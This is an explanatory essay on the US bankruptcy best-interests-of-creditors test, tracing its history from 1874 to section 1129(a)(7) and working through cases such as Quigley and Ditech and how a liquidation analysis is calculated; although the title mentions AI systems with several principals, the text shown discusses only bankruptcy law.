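# The best-interests-of-creditors test in Chapter 11, and what it suggests about baselines for AI systems with several principals

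## How a majority of creditors can bind the rest

The best-interests-of-creditors test is a rule of United States bankruptcy law that limits what a majority of creditors can impose on a minority. When a company in financial trouble reorganizes instead of closing down, most of its creditors can agree to accept less than they are owed, and their agreement also binds the creditors who voted no. Under the test, each creditor who has not accepted the deal must still receive a minimum, or floor, equal to what that creditor would have received if a trustee had sold everything the company owned and shared out the money. The rule is now in section 1129(a)(7) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1978, but a looser version dates back to 1874.

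### Debts, owners and two kinds of bankruptcy

A failing company usually owes money to many people on different terms. The most important difference is whether a creditor has a lien, which the U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* defines as the right to take and hold or sell the debtor's property as security for a debt. A bank that lends against a factory has a lien and can be repaid from the factory's value, so its debt is secured. A supplier who delivers goods and sends an invoice is an unsecured creditor, with only the company's promise to pay. Some unsecured claims, such as money owed to the trustee who runs the case, have priority over ordinary ones. Shareholders hold interests, meaning ownership stakes, rather than claims, and they ordinarily take what is left after the creditors. The word "holder" covers both creditors and owners.

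A company can go through bankruptcy in two main ways. Chapter 7 is liquidation, in which a trustee takes over the assets, turns them into cash and distributes the cash, subject to the rights of secured creditors, according to the U.S. Courts' overview in *Process*. Chapter 11 is reorganization, in which the company normally keeps control of its assets and continues to trade while a plan is prepared. At first only the company can propose a plan, but others may be able to later. The plan groups claims and interests with similar rights into classes and specifies what each class will receive, such as cash, new notes payable over several years, or shares in the reorganized business. Whoever proposes the plan also sends creditors a disclosure statement with enough information to judge it. Creditors vote, and the court holds a hearing and decides whether to confirm the plan. Confirmation replaces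 the old contracts with the rights in the plan and generally discharges the earlier debts, according to the U.S. Courts' guide to *Chapter 11*.

Reorganization is useful because a working business is often worth more than its parts. Nineteenth-century railroads were the extreme case. In the 1986 opinion *In Re Jeppson*, Judge Clark of the Utah bankruptcy court recounts that a troubled railroad was generally too large for any single buyer and too integrated to split up, so liquidation would have raised only a small fraction of its actual value. Reorganization procedure in the United States began with those railroad cases.

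From here on, the example is a simpler company. It is worth $100m as a going concern, meaning if it keeps operating. In a break-up sale, its assets would fetch $66m and the sale would cost $6m. The company owes $50m to a bank with a lien on all its assets and $80m to unsecured creditors.

### The voting rule

Only some holders get a meaningful vote. A class is impaired if the plan changes its legal rights, for instance by paying less than the full debt or paying it later. The law conclusively presumes that an unimpaired class accepts the plan. It treats a class that receives nothing as rejecting the plan, so that class doesn't need to vote either.

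Under section 1126(c) of the Bankruptcy Code (*Acceptance of plan*), a class of creditors that votes on a plan accepts it if the creditors in favor hold at least two-thirds of the amount and more than half of the number of allowed claims voted. The courts' guide describes these fractions less precisely, as shares of the whole class. A class of owners has to meet only the threshold for amount.

Counting only the votes cast makes a large difference in practice. If a class has forty creditors with claims totalling $12m, and only ten of them, with claims totalling $3m, vote, then six of those ten can carry the class as long as they hold $2m between them. The thirty creditors who didn't vote, with claims totalling $9m, are then part of an accepting class. The Senate report of 1978 notes that this was a choice. Under Chapter X, the older procedure for large corporations, the fractions had referred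 to all the allowed claims in a class.

The amount requirement stops many small creditors from outvoting the few who have most of the money at risk, and the number requirement stops one very large creditor from deciding alone. A court can also exclude votes that a party cast or obtained in bad faith. These rules don't protect a creditor who is outvoted in good faith.

The American Bankruptcy Institute, or ABI, describes the power to bind dissenters within a class as the "linchpin" of Chapter 11, something a company cannot do outside bankruptcy. (If a whole class votes no, the court may still be able to confirm the plan by cramdown, under further conditions.)

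### What goes wrong when everyone must agree

Suppose the example company privately offers each of its unsecured creditors part of what it owes them, and every one of them would prefer this to a break-up sale. Under ordinary contract law, the settlement binds only those who sign it. A supplier with a claim of $1m might therefore reason that it should refuse. If the others sign, the company will have shed most of its debt and will be in a good position to pay the supplier in full, so the supplier should sue. If the others don't sign, the deal will fail anyway, and the supplier loses nothing by refusing.

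If the company insists that every creditor sign, the supplier's position improves further. Because its refusal would end the deal, it can demand an extra payment for its consent, up to everything the others stand to gain. Every other creditor can do the same, and their demands can easily add up to more than the value the deal creates. The deal then fails, and the business goes to a break-up sale that nobody wanted.

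The holdout problem was a practical nuisance long before anyone modeled it as a game. Clark describes creditors who threatened to force a debtor into bankruptcy unless it settled their own claims on favorable terms. Billig (1933), in *Corporate Reorganization*, observed that anyone winding up an insolvent estate outside court needed virtually unanimous consent to be safe from later trouble. ABI notes that small and medium-sized companies still run into holdouts when they attempt private settlements.

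Majority voting solves the holdout problem because a plan no longer needs every creditor's consent. But it overrides creditors who object in good faith as well as those holding out for better terms. Some creditors refuse because they think the business is finished and want to be paid before it loses more value, and they may be right. Members of the majority may also have reasons for voting yes that have nothing to do with the value of their old claims.

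Billig's main example is Morris White, Inc., one of the world's largest makers of women's handbags until the Depression. In 1931 its banks, which already controlled it, put it into an equity receivership, the court-supervised procedure that large companies used before Congress wrote reorganization into the bankruptcy statute. Under the creditors' committee's plan, the founder's wife would buy the assets privately and pass them to a new company. The Whites would hold all the common stock without putting in new money, and Morris White would draw a salary of $60,000 a year for three years. Apart from preferred creditors and those with very small claims, creditors would get no cash, only unsecured notes for a fifth of what the old company owed them and preferred stock for the rest.

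The banks and the merchandise suppliers favored this, but pledged assets largely protected the banks, and the suppliers expected to sell goods to the new company. The dissenters were mostly credit insurers, who had no future business to gain and wanted a public sale and cash. They also complained, with some reason, that nobody had made an inventory. The original court filing had claimed assets of more than $4m, when the available assets were worth at most a quarter of that. Counsel for the receiver gave a value of about $462,500 for the merchandise alone in a continuing business, and reported a committee estimate of $357,000 in a forced sale.

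The trial court approved the plan anyway. An appeals court then proposed a remedy close to the modern test, which was to appraise the assets as if at a public sale and pay the dissenters their share of that value in cash. In May 1933 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial court had acted on inadequate information, without deciding whether dissenters had any such right. By then the new company had itself gone bankrupt and its tangible assets had sold for $53,850. The Depression may explain much of that collapse, so it does not prove that the plan was foolish when the majority made it, though it does make the dissenters' preference for early cash look reasonable.

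### From a phrase to a comparison, 1874 to 1978

American law has guaranteed dissenting creditors a minimum for as long as it has let a majority bind them to a partial payment. At common law, a composition (an agreement to accept part payment in full satisfaction of a debt) bound only the creditors who agreed to it. English statutes gradually relaxed this rule during the nineteenth century. An 1849 act let a very large majority bind the rest, but English judges read it to require the debtor to hand over all his property first. Later acts dropped that condition and settled on a majority of creditors in number and three-fourths of the debt in value.

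In June 1874, Congress amended the bankruptcy act then in force to include the English composition procedure, with one addition that proved important. The English court had only to check that the creditors had passed the resolution properly, while the American court also had to satisfy itself that the composition was "for the best interest of all concerned."

A challenge came within months in *In re Reiman et al*, which the District Court for the Southern District of New York decided in October 1874. The firm of M. Reiman & Co. owed about $158,000 to seventy-four creditors and offered thirty cents on the dollar, ten in cash and twenty in notes due over the following months. Forty-two creditors attended the meeting or sent proxies, and forty voted yes. The other two, A. T. Stewart & Co. and Lazard Frères, held almost a quarter of the debt represented at the meeting, so the resolution cleared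 the three-fourths requirement by only $1,039.17.

The dissenters argued that the amendment was unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress make laws on "the subject of Bankruptcies", and in their view a bankruptcy law had always required the debtor to surrender all his property for distribution. They argued that a law releasing the debtor without that surrender merely confiscated, for his benefit, the debts owed to creditors who had not agreed.

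Judge Blatchford rejected this, and his reasoning leaned on the floor. Bankruptcy law already allowed a debtor's release without every creditor's assent once his property had gone to pay his debts. There was no good reason, he thought, to demand unanimity for a composition that gave each creditor substantially as large a share as the property could pay. If the offer was smaller than that, it was not in the best interest of all concerned, and the court had to refuse it however many creditors had voted yes. So the protection for dissenters was part of what made the majority's power lawful in the first place. (M. Reiman & Co. still had to go back to its creditors. The resolution promised notes "satisfactorily indorsed" without fixing who would indorse them.)

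Blatchford's standard was what the property could pay "or can reasonably be expected to pay", but he did not specify how to work that out. In its own statement, the firm listed assets of a nominal $106,897, about 68 cents for each dollar of debt, and it offered creditors thirty. Nominal figures in an insolvent firm's books are often far too high, and the objections that the judge discusses did not concern the amount. But a creditor who wanted to dispute the amount would not have known whether to argue from the books, from a forced sale or from the value of the business as it stood.

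Section 12 of the Bankruptcy Act of 1898 kept the idea. A debtor could make an offer to his unsecured creditors, and it bound them all if a majority in number and amount accepted it and the court found it in the creditors' best interests. In Clark's reconstruction, the theory was already the modern one, that a minority should not be able to insist on an immediate sale if all creditors would get at least as much as in a liquidation. But section 12 had no specific provisions for secured creditors or shareholders and did not distinguish classes of creditors. In practice it served small personal businesses, which is why a company like Morris White ended up in a receivership.

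Congress supplemented section 12 in 1933 and replaced it in 1938 with Chapter XI of the Chandler Act. Chapter XI left the existing management in charge, while Chapter X, for larger corporations, typically replaced it with a trustee. Big companies noticed the difference and took over the procedure meant for small ones, and the drafters of the 1978 Code accepted this by building the new Chapter 11 on similar lines (Lubben, 2025).

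By that time lawyers had settled on liquidation value as the meaning of "best interests of creditors" for a business. The evidence is a little indirect, and comes from the 1978 Code's treatment of bankrupt cities. In a statement printed with section 943 of the U.S. Code, the sponsors wrote that for a city the test does not mean liquidation value "as under chapter XI", so the phrase evidently had a different meaning for cities than for companies.

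For companies, the 1978 drafters replaced the phrase "best interests" with a specific comparison, although the sponsors' statement still used the old name for the test. Section 1129(a)(7), under *Confirmation of plan* in the U.S. Code, compares what each holder would receive under the plan with what that holder would receive in a Chapter 7 liquidation on the plan's effective date. The earlier wording left room to weigh a loss to one creditor against gains to the others, because the 1874 court had to be satisfied about "all concerned" and the court under section 12 about "the creditors". Under the 1978 wording, the plan fails if even one holder who has not accepted it would do better in a liquidation.

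## What the statute guarantees each creditor

Section 1129(a)(7) of the U.S. Code applies to impaired classes of claims or interests. For each holder who has not accepted the plan, it compares the value of what the holder would "receive or retain" on account of the claim or interest under the plan with the value of what the holder would receive or retain in a Chapter 7 liquidation. It is fairly well settled who has the guarantee, but courts disagree much more about what the comparison should include, particularly whether it should count a creditor's rights against people other than the bankrupt company.

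### Who has the guarantee

The test applies only to impaired classes, so a company can avoid it for any class whose rights the plan leaves unchanged. That can be expensive if the company disputes what it owes. Klein (1997), in *In re Sierra-Cal*, noted that leaving a disputed debt unimpaired could mean setting aside enough cash to pay the largest possible award.

Within an impaired class, the guarantee belongs to each holder separately. This matters even though a plan ordinarily has to treat all the claims in a class alike, because two creditors in the same class can fare differently in a liquidation. For example, a plan might pay two suppliers twenty cents on the dollar but cancel a right that only one of them has, to sue the company's parent. That supplier may end up worse off than in a liquidation, while the other ends up better off.

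The sponsors of the 1978 Code explained why members of accepting and rejecting classes both need the test. Once a class accepts the plan, the court can confirm it for that class without deciding whether the plan is "fair and equitable", the standard for cramdown. A creditor outvoted within that class therefore can't rely on that standard, and the liquidation comparison becomes the main limit on how little the plan can pay it.

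The cramdown standard protects a class that votes no, and it is usually more demanding than the best-interests test. The sponsors gave members of such a class the best-interests test as well, to cover "rare cramdown cases" in which the class would receive more in a liquidation. This could happen if a business is losing money and is worth more in pieces. A plan might keep it running, give all the shares to the creditors who voted no, and give nothing to anyone junior to them. Those creditors would own the whole business but have less than they would have received in a liquidation.

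In Klein's words, the test "cannot be finessed" by a cramdown. Section 1129(b)(1) lets a court confirm a plan that fails paragraph (8), which requires every class to accept the plan or be unimpaired, but the plan must still meet the other applicable requirements, including paragraph (7).

### Giving up the guarantee

Each creditor can waive the guarantee only for itself, by accepting the plan. A class vote binds an outvoted creditor to the plan but does not count as that creditor's acceptance. In the earlier example of a class of forty, only the six creditors who voted yes have waived the guarantee. The four who voted no and the thirty who did not vote still have it.

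The test protects even a creditor who isn't allowed to vote, as *Sierra-Cal* shows. The company had run a hotel at South Lake Tahoe and sold it for $2.75m. Undisputed unsecured claims came to only about $7,500, while a former tenant claimed more than $175,000. The company disputed the tenant's claim, so the tenant couldn't vote unless the court temporarily allowed the claim. Klein held that the test protected the tenant anyway, because section 1129(a)(7) refers to a "claim" without requiring that the court has allowed it, and the Code's definition of a claim includes disputed and contingent rights to payment. He gave the tenant an even chance of winning and valued the claim at $87,500 for the test.

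The plan failed because it did not offer unsecured creditors the interest they would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation. An entity controlled by the company president's family had received payments and security that a Chapter 7 trustee could recover, and the trustee would pay the entity nothing until it returned them. That would leave enough to pay the unsecured creditors in full, with interest from the start of the case.

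A plan that fails the comparison can go ahead unchanged only if every creditor who would do better in a liquidation accepts it. Klein called this a "pocket veto" because any one of those creditors can block the plan by withholding acceptance. A plan that pays some creditors less than the floor therefore brings back the holdout problem among them.

### What a plan has to be worth

If the example company were broken up, the bank would take $50m of the $60m left after sale costs, ignoring a trustee's fees. The remaining $10m would pay unsecured creditors 12.5 cents on the dollar, so a supplier with a $1m claim has a floor of about $125,000.

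The comparison uses values on the plan's effective date, so a later payment counts only at its present value. Suppose the plan offers this supplier a single payment of $150,000 after three years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the payment is worth about $112,700 on the effective date, and the plan fails the test. At 5% it is worth about $129,600, and the plan passes. The supplier and the company may therefore agree on the value of every asset in the business and still disagree about whether the plan passes, because they use different discount rates.

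On the plan's side, the test counts only property that the holder receives "on account of" its claim. The suppliers who backed the Morris White plan had future sales in mind. Profits on those sales are payment for future goods, so they should not count toward the minimum that the test guarantees a supplier who voted no. If they did, a company could satisfy the test for suppliers it still buys from by citing their expected sales, while paying them very little of the old debt.

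The guarantee also doesn't entitle creditors to the best plan available. Norris McLaughlin's *Best Interests of Creditors Test* (2021), a set of slides for practitioners, cites the 1990 *Crowthers McCall* decision for the point that the only alternative a court must consider is the dividend in a Chapter 7 liquidation. If a plan pays a creditor twenty cents on the dollar and a liquidation would have paid less, the creditor has no objection under section 1129(a)(7), even if it can prove that a different reorganization would have paid forty.

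Secured creditors whose collateral is worth less than their debt have a different floor. Such a lender normally has a secured claim for the collateral's value and an unsecured claim for the shortfall, but under section 1111(b)(2), a class of these lenders can often choose to treat the whole debt as secured. The sponsors of the Code gave the example of a $15m loan against real estate that was once worth $18m and is now worth $12m. If the lender makes the election, the court can still confirm a plan that lets the debtor keep the property, even if the lender objects, provided that the lien still secures $15m, the payments total at least $15m, and their present value is at least $12m.

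For a class that has made this choice, section 1129(a)(7) requires only that each holder receive the value of its interest in the collateral, which is $12m in this example. The lender has given up its separate claim for the $3m shortfall in return for a larger lien, which lets it benefit if the property recovers in value. Under the ordinary comparison, it might also count whatever Chapter 7 would have paid on the shortfall, and so get back part of what it gave up.

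### The court has to make the comparison

Farwest Pump, an Arizona company that used to drill wells, and the official committee representing its unsecured creditors proposed rival plans. The company's plan would have left its owners in charge and paid unsecured creditors about 40.75% of their claims over six years. The committee wanted to put the company's property into a trust and sell it. The bankruptcy court made its own estimate that unsecured creditors would receive 48.35% in a liquidation, and it rejected the company's plan partly because the plan paid less than that.

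That result depended heavily on one asset, the company's insurance claims for money an executive had embezzled. In its analysis, the company expected to collect nothing on them, while the committee expected full recovery. The court assumed a recovery of half of $700,000. By the company's calculation, leaving out the claims would have lowered the liquidation figure to 24.9%, and its plan would have passed easily.

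The court then confirmed the committee's plan without any such calculation, because it thought a liquidating plan "necessarily" gave creditors full liquidation value. *In re Farwest Pump Company* (Lafferty, 2020), a decision of the Ninth Circuit's Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, set that order aside. A liquidating plan can pay less than Chapter 7, for instance if the person who runs it charges more than a Chapter 7 trustee would. The lower court had also remarked that the committee's plan might pay less than the company's, which would put it below 40.75%, well under the 48.35% floor. The committee's own expert had estimated 47%, which was also below the floor.

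Judge Taylor agreed with the result but was more sympathetic to the committee. Most of the assets would fetch the same amount whoever sold them, and the committee's plan would save a trustee's commission of about $76,900. Without the expert's 47% figure, Taylor would have treated the missing finding as harmless error. Lafferty also accepted that comparing categories of assets might sometimes be enough, without an exact percentage. The decision is not binding precedent, but the panel's main point is hard to dispute, because the guarantee would mean little if a court could assume that a plan meets it.

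### Rights that would survive a Chapter 7 sale

In Credit Slips' *Ditech, Reverse Mortgages, Consumer Concerns, and Section 363(o)* (2019), a bankruptcy teacher wrote that courts rarely reject a plan under section 1129(a)(7), and that judges even more rarely explain such a rejection at length. The comment was about the Ditech case, where the dispute had little to do with the value of the company's assets.

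Ditech made mortgage loans and serviced them, which includes collecting payments from borrowers. It had agreements with about a million consumers, and thousands of complaints and lawsuits were pending over matters such as misstated accounts and wrongful foreclosures. Its plan was to sell the business to new owners "free and clear", so that borrowers could not pursue the buyers over what Ditech had done.

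Congress restricted bankruptcy sales of consumer loans in 2005. Under section 363(o) of the Code, someone who buys these loans in a section 363 sale remains subject to the borrowers' related claims and defenses, to the same extent as if the sale had taken place outside that section. If Ditech had lost a homeowner's payments, for example, the homeowner might still be able to raise the error against the loan's new owner.

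Ditech proposed to sell through the plan and so avoid section 363. Garrity (2019), in *In re Ditech Holding Corporation*, agreed that section 363(o) did not apply to such a sale. He did hold that the plan could not take away the borrowers' right of recoupment, which broadly lets them reduce what they owe on a loan by what the lender owes them on it. But a Chapter 7 trustee has no plan and can sell free and clear only under section 363, so the borrowers would lose rights in Chapter 11 that they would keep in Chapter 7.

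Ditech's liquidation analysis left those rights out. According to the analysis, borrowers would receive nothing in Chapter 7, while the plan offered them a $5m fund, less expenses, from the lenders' collateral. The plan passes the test on those figures, but Garrity held that they were incomplete because a borrower who could still make a claim against the buyer would "retain" something.

The company objected that this would indirectly bring section 363(o) into Chapter 11. Garrity answered that the comparison has to use Chapter 7 law as it stands, even where Chapter 11 has no equivalent rule. He relied on *In re Quigley* (2010), where Judge Bernstein gave the example of an insolvent partnership. A Chapter 7 trustee, unlike a Chapter 11 trustee, can sue the general partners for the shortfall, so the test has to include what the Chapter 7 trustee would probably collect.

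Ditech also argued that the borrowers' rights were too speculative to count because no buyer would take the loans with these liabilities attached. But its own liquidation analysis had assumed that a trustee would find buyers, and Garrity held the company to that assumption. Ditech's stronger point was that a company that buys another's assets usually doesn't become liable for the seller's conduct. Many borrowers might have recovered nothing from the buyers even with section 363(o). Garrity accepted that this would depend on the facts of each claim.

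Nobody established what the rights were worth. Ditech's adviser justified the $5m using past payouts, which for the main subsidiary averaged $28 for written complaints that never became lawsuits and about $4,953 for lawsuits, but he did not assess the merits of the borrowers' claims. The buyers of the reverse-mortgage business had negotiated a $10m price cut in case they had to take over the consumer liabilities. This suggests that the liabilities were not trivial, though the buyers' expected costs would have included legal fees as well as payments to borrowers. Garrity rejected the plan because Ditech had the burden of proving that $5m was enough and had not done so, but he did not find that it was too little.

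Ditech had warned that its lenders would almost certainly withdraw their support or foreclose if the court rejected the sales in the plan. It later agreed to preserve some of the homeowners' claims, including the right to have mistakes on their loans fixed. This cleared the way for the sales, according to ABI's *Ditech Deal With Homeowners Paves Way for $1.8 Billion Sale*, which relayed a Bloomberg News report. Garrity then confirmed a revised plan, according to Zeituni's article for bankruptcy practitioners.

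### Claims against third parties

The *Quigley* case raised a similar problem on a larger scale. Quigley made heat-resistant products, some of which contained asbestos, and by 2004 it faced about 411,100 injury claims. About 280,000 of those claimants had also made claims against Pfizer, which had owned Quigley since 1968. Under section 524(g), a provision for asbestos cases, a Chapter 11 plan can send all asbestos claims to a trust and bar the claimants from suing the company or certain related parties. Quigley's plan would have barred them from suing Pfizer in return for Pfizer's contributions.

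Under Quigley's plan, claimants who had not already settled with Pfizer would have received an estimated 7.5% of their claims. Quigley's analysis indicated that they would receive far less if it were liquidated. The claimants objected that in Chapter 7 they could still sue Pfizer, and Judge Bernstein agreed that the comparison had to include the value of that right.

To value these lawsuits, Bernstein looked at the settlement record. From 1985 to 2004, Pfizer had paid more than $1.2 billion in insurance money to settle asbestos claims against the two companies, and its own share of the cost was 23%. A former Pfizer lawyer testified that Pfizer had never paid anything to settle a claim over a Quigley product. According to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, he had testified otherwise in his deposition and couldn't explain why Pfizer would have paid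 over $311 million for the very few cases about its own products. Bernstein used the 23% figure, and 7.5% was far too low by comparison.

The court applied the same percentage to future claims when it considered the separate requirements of section 524(g). It estimated Pfizer's likely liability at $613m in present value and valued Pfizer's contribution at $216.2m. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel (2013), a law firm that represented Quigley, a later plan passed the best-interests test in 2013 with the 23% allocation still in place.

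The law firm Weil, which acted for the debtors in Ditech, quotes Bernstein's view, based on the word "retain", that the test "is not limited to comparing distributions". Courts in Delaware and New York have reasoned similarly. In *SunEdison* (2017), the New York court thought that the plan could not release one class's claims against third parties, although that class would receive nothing in either Chapter 11 or Chapter 7, because its members would keep those claims in Chapter 7.

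A California bankruptcy court took a narrower view in *Plant Insulation* (2012), another asbestos case. Several of the company's insurers had paid into a trust in exchange for protection from further claims. Insurers that had refused to settle objected that the plan would cancel their right to make the settling insurers share the cost of past payments, a right they would have kept in Chapter 7. The court held that this right did not count under the test, because the Code defines a claim as a liability of the debtor. It distinguished *Quigley* because Pfizer was liable for the same injuries as Quigley, whereas the insurers' rights against each other could never be claims against the debtor. Garrity declined to follow this decision. He accepted the definition of a claim but didn't think it meant that everything a creditor receives or retains has to come from the debtor.

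### The case for a narrow comparison and for a broad one

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. For one creditor, let $P$ be what the plan pays and $L$ what a Chapter 7 trustee would pay. Let $R_P$ and $R_L$ be the value of the creditor's other relevant rights after the plan and after the liquidation. The narrow test is

$$P \ge L,$$

and the broad test is

$$P + R_P \ge L + R_L.$$

If the creditor's other rights are worth the same under the plan as in a liquidation, the two tests give the same result. If the plan destroys rights that a liquidation would leave intact, the broad test requires the plan to pay for them. The plan in *Quigley* passed the narrow test but failed the broad one. For each dollar of a claim, $P$ was 7.5 cents, $R_P$ was zero and $R_L$ was about 23 cents.

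The best argument for the narrow test is that it separates two questions. The first is whether the plan's division of the company's property is at least as good as a liquidation, which the comparison checks. The second is whether the plan may also cancel a creditor's rights against someone else, which a separate rule should decide. That rule should arguably be stricter, because a creditor shouldn't lose a lawsuit against a solvent parent company just because an appraiser thinks the plan pays enough for it. With such a rule in place, the comparison can ignore those rights.

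A narrow test is also much easier to apply. One estimate of the liquidation dividend is usually enough for a whole class, while outside rights can differ from one creditor to the next, as they did among Ditech's borrowers. A broader test also risks bringing back the holdout problem. In *Rimgale* (1982), a federal appeals court considered the version of the test in Chapter 13, the chapter for individuals who repay debts over time. A creditor with a court judgment argued that the plan had to pay it in full because the judgment would have survived a Chapter 7 case. The court refused to count later collections on the judgment, partly because creditors like this one would have had "a virtual veto". Garrity thought the case was beside the point because the Chapter 13 provision covers only what a creditor would "be paid", not what it would retain, but the concern about vetoes doesn't depend on that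 wording.

The word "retain" supports the broad test less than its defenders suggest, because it has meaning even on a narrow reading, since lenders can retain liens and owners can retain shares. A better argument for the broad test is that the narrow test counts what creditors receive under a plan but not what they give up in exchange. Pfizer's money helped to fund the payments under Quigley's plan, so it would raise $P$, but the lawsuits that creditors had to give up would not be counted. A third party with a large liability could then escape it by paying slightly more than the liquidation dividend, which is often close to zero. The plan would pass the test even though creditors would be worse off than in a liquidation.

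Bernstein's version of the broad test also has limits that partly answer the veto objection. He counted claims against third parties only to the extent that the plan would release them, and only if their value was neither speculative nor impossible to estimate. A company can always avoid the problem by leaving those rights alone. The cost objection remains, and Ditech illustrates it, since the court never learned what the borrowers' rights were worth. But if a plan would cancel a right that a liquidation would preserve, it seems fair to make whoever proposes the plan value that right. The broad test looks right for those cases, at least where no other rule protects the creditor.

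### After *Purdue*

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (June 2024), the Supreme Court supplied much of the separate rule that the narrow test needs. Under the bankruptcy plan of Purdue, which made the opioid OxyContin, members of the Sackler family would have paid up to $6 billion in exchange for an end to opioid claims against them. The Sacklers owned the company but were not bankrupt themselves. Five of the nine justices held that the Code does not authorize a plan to cancel such claims without the consent of the people who hold them. An ordinary Chapter 11 plan therefore can't impose such a release on an unwilling creditor by paying more than the floor, and courts applying the best-interests test usually have no lost lawsuit to value.

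The ruling did not settle all of the old dispute. The majority recognized that Congress had provided separately for asbestos cases in section 524(g), so the disagreement between *Quigley* and *Plant Insulation* could recur in the same form. The ruling also did not address sales like Ditech's, in which a buyer takes assets free of claims about the seller's conduct. The Court expressly left open what counts as consent and whether a plan that pays claims against a third party in full can release them.

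Consent has become the most litigated of these questions. Many plans release third parties unless a creditor ticks a box to opt out. Within weeks of *Purdue*, a Texas bankruptcy court approved such a release in *Robertshaw*, reasoning that creditors who had proper notice and didn't opt out had consented. A month later, a Delaware bankruptcy court was stricter in *Smallhold*. It was willing to bind creditors who had voted on the plan without opting out, but not those who hadn't voted.

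Under *Smallhold*, a creditor can vote against a plan, overlook the opt-out box and lose its claim against a third party. Because it has not accepted the plan, it is still entitled to the floor under section 1129(a)(7), but it is less clear whether the lost claim counts toward that floor. One can argue that it shouldn't, because the creditor could have kept the claim by ticking the box. This argument is persuasive for a bank with lawyers who read the ballot, but much weaker for someone like a Ditech borrower, who may not have understood that there was a claim to lose.

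## How the hypothetical liquidation is calculated

Whoever proposes a plan normally supports it with a liquidation analysis, a table that starts with the company's assets and works down to what a Chapter 7 trustee would have left for each class. The imagined sale starts on the plan's effective date, according to *A Simplified Approach to the Best-interests Test in Complex Bankruptcies*, an article in ABI's journal. The sale will probably never happen, and Klein conceded that the exercise involves "a considerable degree of speculation".

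For ordinary unsecured creditors, the calculation comes down to one fraction:

$$d = \frac{A + R - C - S - P}{U}$$

Here $d$ is the dividend, the share of each claim that the trustee could pay. $A$ is what the assets would sell for, $R$ is what the trustee would recover through lawsuits, and $C$ is the cost of the liquidation. $S$ is the debt with liens on the assets, $P$ is the unsecured debt with priority, and $U$ is the total of ordinary unsecured claims. The example company has no lawsuits or priority debts, so subtracting $6m and $50m from $66m leaves $10m to pay $80m of claims, or 12.5%.

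### What the assets would fetch

The analysis usually starts with the balance sheet, which records most assets at cost less depreciation. It then replaces each figure with an estimated sale price. Klein described these sale prices as the depressed prices that sellers typically get in distress sales.

The best evidence on liquidation estimates comes from *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2023), which uses about 400 liquidation analyses from public companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2000 and 2018 and later emerged from it. The analyses assume an orderly liquidation, in which the company stops operating and sells everything over six months to a year. The estimates often come from specialist appraisal firms that also conduct many real liquidations.

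On average across industries, plant and equipment would fetch 35% of book value, inventory 45%, receivables (money that customers owe) 61%, and intangible assets such as patents and licenses 25%. These rates vary widely by industry. Car dealers' inventory would fetch 88%, because another dealer can sell the same cars, while restaurants' would fetch 15%, because most of it is fresh food. Plant and equipment fetches the least when it is hard to move, built for one user or quick to wear out, and these three characteristics explain nearly 40% of the variation across industries.

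Lyondell Chemical's liquidation analysis shows how far expected proceeds can fall below book value. Plant and equipment was on the books at $9.4bn but was expected to bring in $1.6bn. The estimate for inventory was $1.4bn, against a book value of $1.9bn, and the estimate for $305m of prepaid expenses and similar items was zero. Prepaid insurance, for example, is an asset on a company's books, but a buyer of its machinery has no use for it.

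For whole companies in the sample, liquidation value averaged about 45% of book assets. The median company would have fetched 51% of its going-concern value, and the middle half ranged from 32% to 74%. The example company's sale proceeds, $66m against a going-concern value of $100m, are on the high side but not unusual. Its $6m of costs are also normal, since Kermani and Ma put liquidation overhead at 5% to 10% of the proceeds.

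### Lawsuits and payments that a trustee can undo

A trustee can also raise money by pursuing legal claims. Some of these already belonged to the company, like the insurance claims over embezzled money in the Farwest Pump case. Others exist only because bankruptcy law lets a trustee reverse certain ("avoidable") transfers, commonly a payment shortly before the bankruptcy that let one creditor get ahead of the rest. The trustee recovers the money and shares it among the creditors.

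Accounting for avoidable payments can be awkward for a company, because its own managers or their relatives may have received them. Klein held that a company relying on the best-interests test must disclose the transfers it knows about, even if it has to "inform against its affiliate". In *Sierra-Cal*, the facts about payments to the president's family company came out only when the president testified, after creditors had received the disclosure statement. Klein treated the late disclosure as a separate reason to refuse confirmation.

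A court can count these lawsuits without trying them first. Klein thought a judge could look at the whole record and engage in "rational speculation" about which ones a trustee would pursue and how they would turn out. A later Ninth Circuit decision, *Tenderloin Health* (2017), sounds stricter because it requires evidence rather than assumptions. The two are compatible as long as the speculation starts from something in the record, as it did in *Sierra-Cal*, where Klein relied on the president's testimony.

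### Costs and competing claims

Section 326 of the Bankruptcy Code caps a Chapter 7 trustee's fee at 25% of the first $5,000 that the trustee pays out, 10% of the next $45,000, 5% of the amount from there to $1m, and 3% of everything above $1m. Money that goes to secured creditors counts toward the total. If a trustee paid out the example company's $60m, the cap would be about $1.8m. The bank's collateral covers its debt, so the fee would come out of the unsecured creditors' $10m and cut their dividend from 12.5% to about 10.2%. (The example continues to leave the fee out.)

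The cap is only a maximum. In *Sierra-Cal* it came to $37,000, but Klein doubted that a trustee could justify more than $10,000 in fees and expenses, because the hotel company had already turned its property into cash and notes. Large companies usually assume the full 3% and add other costs. Lyondell estimated that about $151m for the trustee, $75m for the trustee's lawyers and other professionals, $158m for selling the plants and $101m for payroll and overhead would together take almost 10% of the proceeds. A trustee would also have to pay any unpaid bills from the Chapter 11 case before ordinary unsecured creditors received anything.

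Liquidation can also lower the dividend by increasing the total claims. Closing a business often creates new claims, for example from landlords whose leases the trustee breaks. Converting a case to Chapter 7 also sets a new deadline for filing claims, which may bring in creditors who missed the old one. If the example company's unsecured claims rose from $80m to $90m, the dividend would fall to 11.1% with no change in the sale proceeds.

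The analysis also needs an amount for each disputed claim. Klein multiplied the claim by the creditor's chance of winning, so the tenant's $175,000 claim became $87,500. He limited that estimate to the best-interests test and said he would be very reluctant to use such a casual figure in a cramdown.

### The order of payment

The trustee first deals with property that is subject to someone else's rights, such as a lien, under section 725. Section 726 then sets the order for everything left:

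1. unsecured claims with priority, including the costs of the case
2. ordinary unsecured claims filed on time
3. ordinary unsecured claims filed late
4. fines, penalties and punitive damages
5. interest on all of these claims from the start of the case
6. the debtor, and through it the owners

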